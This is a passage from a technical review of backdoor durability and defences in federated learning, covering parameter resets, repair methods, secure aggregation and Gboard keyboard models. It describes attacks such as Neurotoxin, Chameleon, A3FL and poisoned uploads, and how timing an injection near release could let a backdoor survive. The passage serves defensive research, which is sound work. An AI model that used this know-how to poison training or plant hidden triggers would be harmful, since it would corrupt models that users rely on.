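Vuillod and colleagues designed periodic resets specifically to speed up forgetting. Every five rounds, they returned 1% of the LoRA parameters to their initial values, which made their rank-2 backdoor fade within a few hundred rounds. Clean accuracy with and without the resets differed by less than 0.5%.

Each reset changes about 740 of the model's 81,400 trainable parameters. The server resets them to initial values taken from the main components of the pretrained weights, so they still hold useful information. It chooses a different 1% each time and returns to the same parameters only after 500 rounds. It has reset 20% of the LoRA parameters after 100 rounds and 60% after 300. The paper describes the reset units as columns of $A$ and rows of $B$, but at rank 2 there are only two of each, so the units are probably the rows of $A$ and the columns of $B$.

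The method builds on the idea that backdoors fade when benign clients' training overwrites them, which happens too slowly at low ranks. It forces this retraining by resetting chosen parameters, which erases what they had learned of both the main task and the backdoor. Benign clients then retrain those parameters on clean data, restoring the main task but not the backdoor. The resets eventually reach every LoRA parameter, so an attacker also gains little by targeting ones that benign clients seldom change.

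The same effect appeared with Neurotoxin, DBA and A3FL. A3FL uses an optimised trigger, which can also work as an adversarial example without any stored backdoor. But if resetting the parameters made the A3FL attack fade, its success on this model must have depended at least partly on what the attacker had stored in them.

It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from faster forgetting after the attacker left. If the resets also ran during the 200-round attack, they may have weakened the backdoor during that time. Starting the resets in round 200 would separate the two effects. Resets cannot remove a backdoor from the frozen pretrained weights.

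### Retraining, early stopping and repair

Retraining on trusted devices deliberately adds benign-only rounds, so a backdoor's lifespan gives a rough estimate of how much retraining is needed. Eleven rounds would have brought the baseline's ASR on the Reddit model below 50%, while Chameleon's striped-wall backdoor would have needed more than 1,100. The operator also has to know which devices to trust, which is easier in a group of hospitals than in a phone network.

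Early stopping can prevent a backdoor by ending training before the model learns it. Vuillod and colleagues' rank-2 model reached 95% clean accuracy before its attack success rate began to rise, so stopping at that point would have avoided the backdoor. But if the model has already learned the backdoor, stopping early preserves it by cutting the benign-only rounds that might have erased it.

Operators may also have good reasons to continue training. The Spanish next-word model in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* was about as useful for next-word prediction after 1,240 rounds as after 1,900. But the keyboard also uses the model for longer suggestions, which it offered 4.2% more often than with an earlier model after 1,240 rounds and 9.5% more often after 1,900.

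Lian and colleagues tested three ways to repair a finished model with only 100 clean images. Fine-tuning trains the model on those images for five epochs. Fine-pruning first removes the parts of the last convolutional stage that respond least to clean images, then fine-tunes. Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that makes the model give the attacker's label, then trains the model to correctly classify images that contain that pattern.

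| Repair | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 87.0% | 86.0% | 85.7% | 80.5% |
| Fine-pruning | 87.0% | 85.6% | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| Neural Cleanse | 87.0% | 20.9% | 85.7% | 79.2% |

On ResNet-18 with the complete trigger in one corner of the image, fine-tuning and fine-pruning barely weakened the backdoor and lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. Neural Cleanse removed most of the backdoor, but it was less effective when the attackers split the trigger across the four corners, reducing the attack success rate only from 92.7% to 58.4%.

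The failure of fine-tuning is less surprising given how little training it involved. Five epochs on 100 images amount to 500 training examples, counting repeats. A single round of the federated experiment used about 10,000, because ten clients each trained for two epochs on about 500 images. Even 100 such rounds lowered the ASR only to 53.2%. The repair test therefore does not show that fine-tuning would fail with more data, though training longer on the same 100 images could reduce accuracy further.

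### What secure aggregation hides

Krum, FLAME, FLTrust and reputation systems all need to examine individual updates, and secure aggregation prevents this. In its basic form, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients have updates of 2, 5 and 1, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. The first two share the secret 37, the first and third share 58, and the last two share 11. The clients send

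$$2 + 37 + 58 = 97$$

$$5 - 37 + 11 \equiv 79$$

$$1 - 58 - 11 \equiv 32$$

The total is 208, which wraps around to 8, the correct sum of the updates. The secrets cancel in the sum, but each number alone looks random to the server.

Secure aggregation also makes norm clipping harder to enforce. In Google's procedure, the phone clips its own update before sending it. The server cannot check that the phone did so, and has to rely on it running genuine code. Simulations that assume the server clips updates reliably leave out this problem. Measures that act on the combined model, such as added noise, parameter resets and repair after training, still work with secure aggregation.

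Zhang and colleagues say that secure aggregation is why deployed systems do not use detection defences. It cannot be the whole reason at Google, which by 2023 had trained more than twenty keyboard models with formal privacy guarantees but had used secure aggregation for only two of those. Training was notably slower with it.

### Keyboard models at Google

Published backdoor experiments use much smaller systems than Google's keyboard, Gboard. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that some published attacks assume control of up to 25% of clients, whereas they consider 0.01% to 0.1% realistic. With about a billion Gboard installations, 25% would be 250 million phones.

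The next table compares Zhang and colleagues' main Reddit experiment with 20 Gboard models that Google described in 2023.

| | Reddit experiment | Gboard models |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in total | 8,000 | 0.8 to 16.6 million (estimated) |
| Clients per round | 10 | At least 6,500 |
| Rounds of training | Up to 2,200 | 430 to 3,600 |
| Participation by one client | 40 consecutive attack rounds in the simulation | At most 2 to 8 rounds in total |
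| Gap between a client's rounds | None during the attack | At least 54 to 909 rounds, depending on the model |

One attacker among ten equally weighted clients contributes 10% of the average, while one among 6,500 contributes 0.015%. In the earlier averaging example, the parameter that rose from 0.50 to 0.60 with ten clients would reach only 0.50015 with 6,500.

A realistic attacker would control many phones. If 0.01% of phones are malicious and every phone is equally likely to take part, a round of 6,500 contains 0.65 malicious updates on average. Over 3,000 rounds that adds up to 1,950, far more than the 40 in the Reddit attack. But each update has a weight of 1/6,500, so their total weight is 0.3, compared with 4 in the Reddit attack. They would also arrive throughout training, which gives benign clients time to undo much of their effect.

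*Toward provably private learning from federated data* reports that when Google trained a Japanese keyboard model, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available devices contributed. Devices available more often, or at unpopular times, were more likely to take part. The share of malicious updates can therefore be higher or lower than the share of malicious devices.

#### Noise for privacy

Google also adds much more noise than most backdoor experiments do. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), it released its first keyboard model with a formal privacy guarantee, for Spanish, in February 2022 and later required such guarantees for all new language models in the keyboard. The noise is meant to make the finished model nearly independent of any one user's data, which also limits what one attacker can achieve.

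In the 2023 models, the noise added to each parameter in the sum of the updates had a standard deviation of $7C$, where $C$ is the clipping limit on the length of each phone's update. A single phone can change any one parameter in the sum by at most $C$, so the noise masks its contribution, but 100 malicious phones that push in the same direction can contribute up to $100C$.

The formal guarantee weakens quickly as the group of devices it covers grows. Google reports it as a number $\rho$, which bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between models trained with and without one device's data. For $k$ devices, the bound becomes $k^2\rho$. With $\rho = 0.5$, the bound is 0.5 for one device but 5,000 for 100 devices, which allows almost any difference between the models.

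It is unknown how this noise affects a backdoor after the attacker leaves. Google's algorithm adds noise to the running total of all updates, so noise from successive rounds partly cancels. Independent noise, by contrast, accumulates from round to round and should erase a backdoor faster. The lifespans that Zhang, Dai and their colleagues measured under weak noise therefore do not apply to Gboard, even after adjusting for the amount of noise.

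### From rounds to days

Google's published figures let us convert rounds into days. The Japanese model took 38 days to complete 3,000 rounds, or about 79 a day, and an English model took 85 days to complete 8,616 rounds, or about 101 a day. At these rates, 100 rounds take between 1 and 1.3 days.

| Simulated backdoor | Lifespan in rounds | At 79 rounds a day | At 101 rounds a day |
|---|---|---|---|
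| Baseline, Reddit | 11 | 3.3 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Neurotoxin, Reddit | 67 | 20 hours | 16 hours |
| Chameleon, striped wall | 1,106 | 14 days | 11 days |

A backdoor with a 100-round lifespan would have to enter the Japanese model in roughly the last day of its 38-day training to be above the threshold at release. If the attacker controlled 0.01% of the 650,000 updates in those last 100 rounds, about 65 would be malicious. Forgetting stops at release because users receive a fixed copy, so a backdoor that survives until then remains until the operator replaces the model.

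These conversions assume that a round in Google's system erases as much of a backdoor as a simulated round, which nobody has shown. A round with 6,500 clients includes many more benign examples than the rounds in the Neurotoxin experiments, which had at most 100 clients, but averaging over more clients also cancels more of the differences between them. Learning rates, privacy noise and the variety of real users' text could also lengthen or shorten the backdoor's lifespan.

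The main durability results from Zhang, Dai, Vuillod, Lian and their colleagues come from simulations and do not show whether anyone has backdoored a deployed federated model. Ordinary product tests might miss such a backdoor. Google compared a recent keyboard model with others on 3.5 million devices per group, using measures such as typing speed and how often users changed words. A backdoor that activates only after a rare phrase would hardly affect these averages.

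### Training on uploaded data

Google's newer system collects encrypted data from phones and then trains in secure hardware on its servers. An attacker who controls only phones can still upload poisoned data, but phones no longer compute updates. The attacker therefore cannot prolong a backdoor by scaling an update, training it to withstand later rounds or, as Neurotoxin does, restricting it to parameters that other participants change little.

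Poisoned uploads can keep affecting the model after the attacker leaves, because the server can reuse them until training ends. One English model was trained on 11.8 million uploads over 5,000 rounds, with 6,500 uploads per round. Each upload appeared at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. If 0.1% of the uploads were poisoned, each round would contain about 6.5 of them on average, even if every malicious phone had disconnected before training began. There would be no period of clean training in which the backdoor could fade, unless the operator later continued training on clean data.

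The new design could also make defence easier, because the training program runs inside secure hardware and can enforce clipping itself. In principle, it could compare individual contributions and reject suspicious ones without revealing them to the operator. Google's paper evaluates the system's privacy, accuracy and speed, but not its resistance to backdoors.
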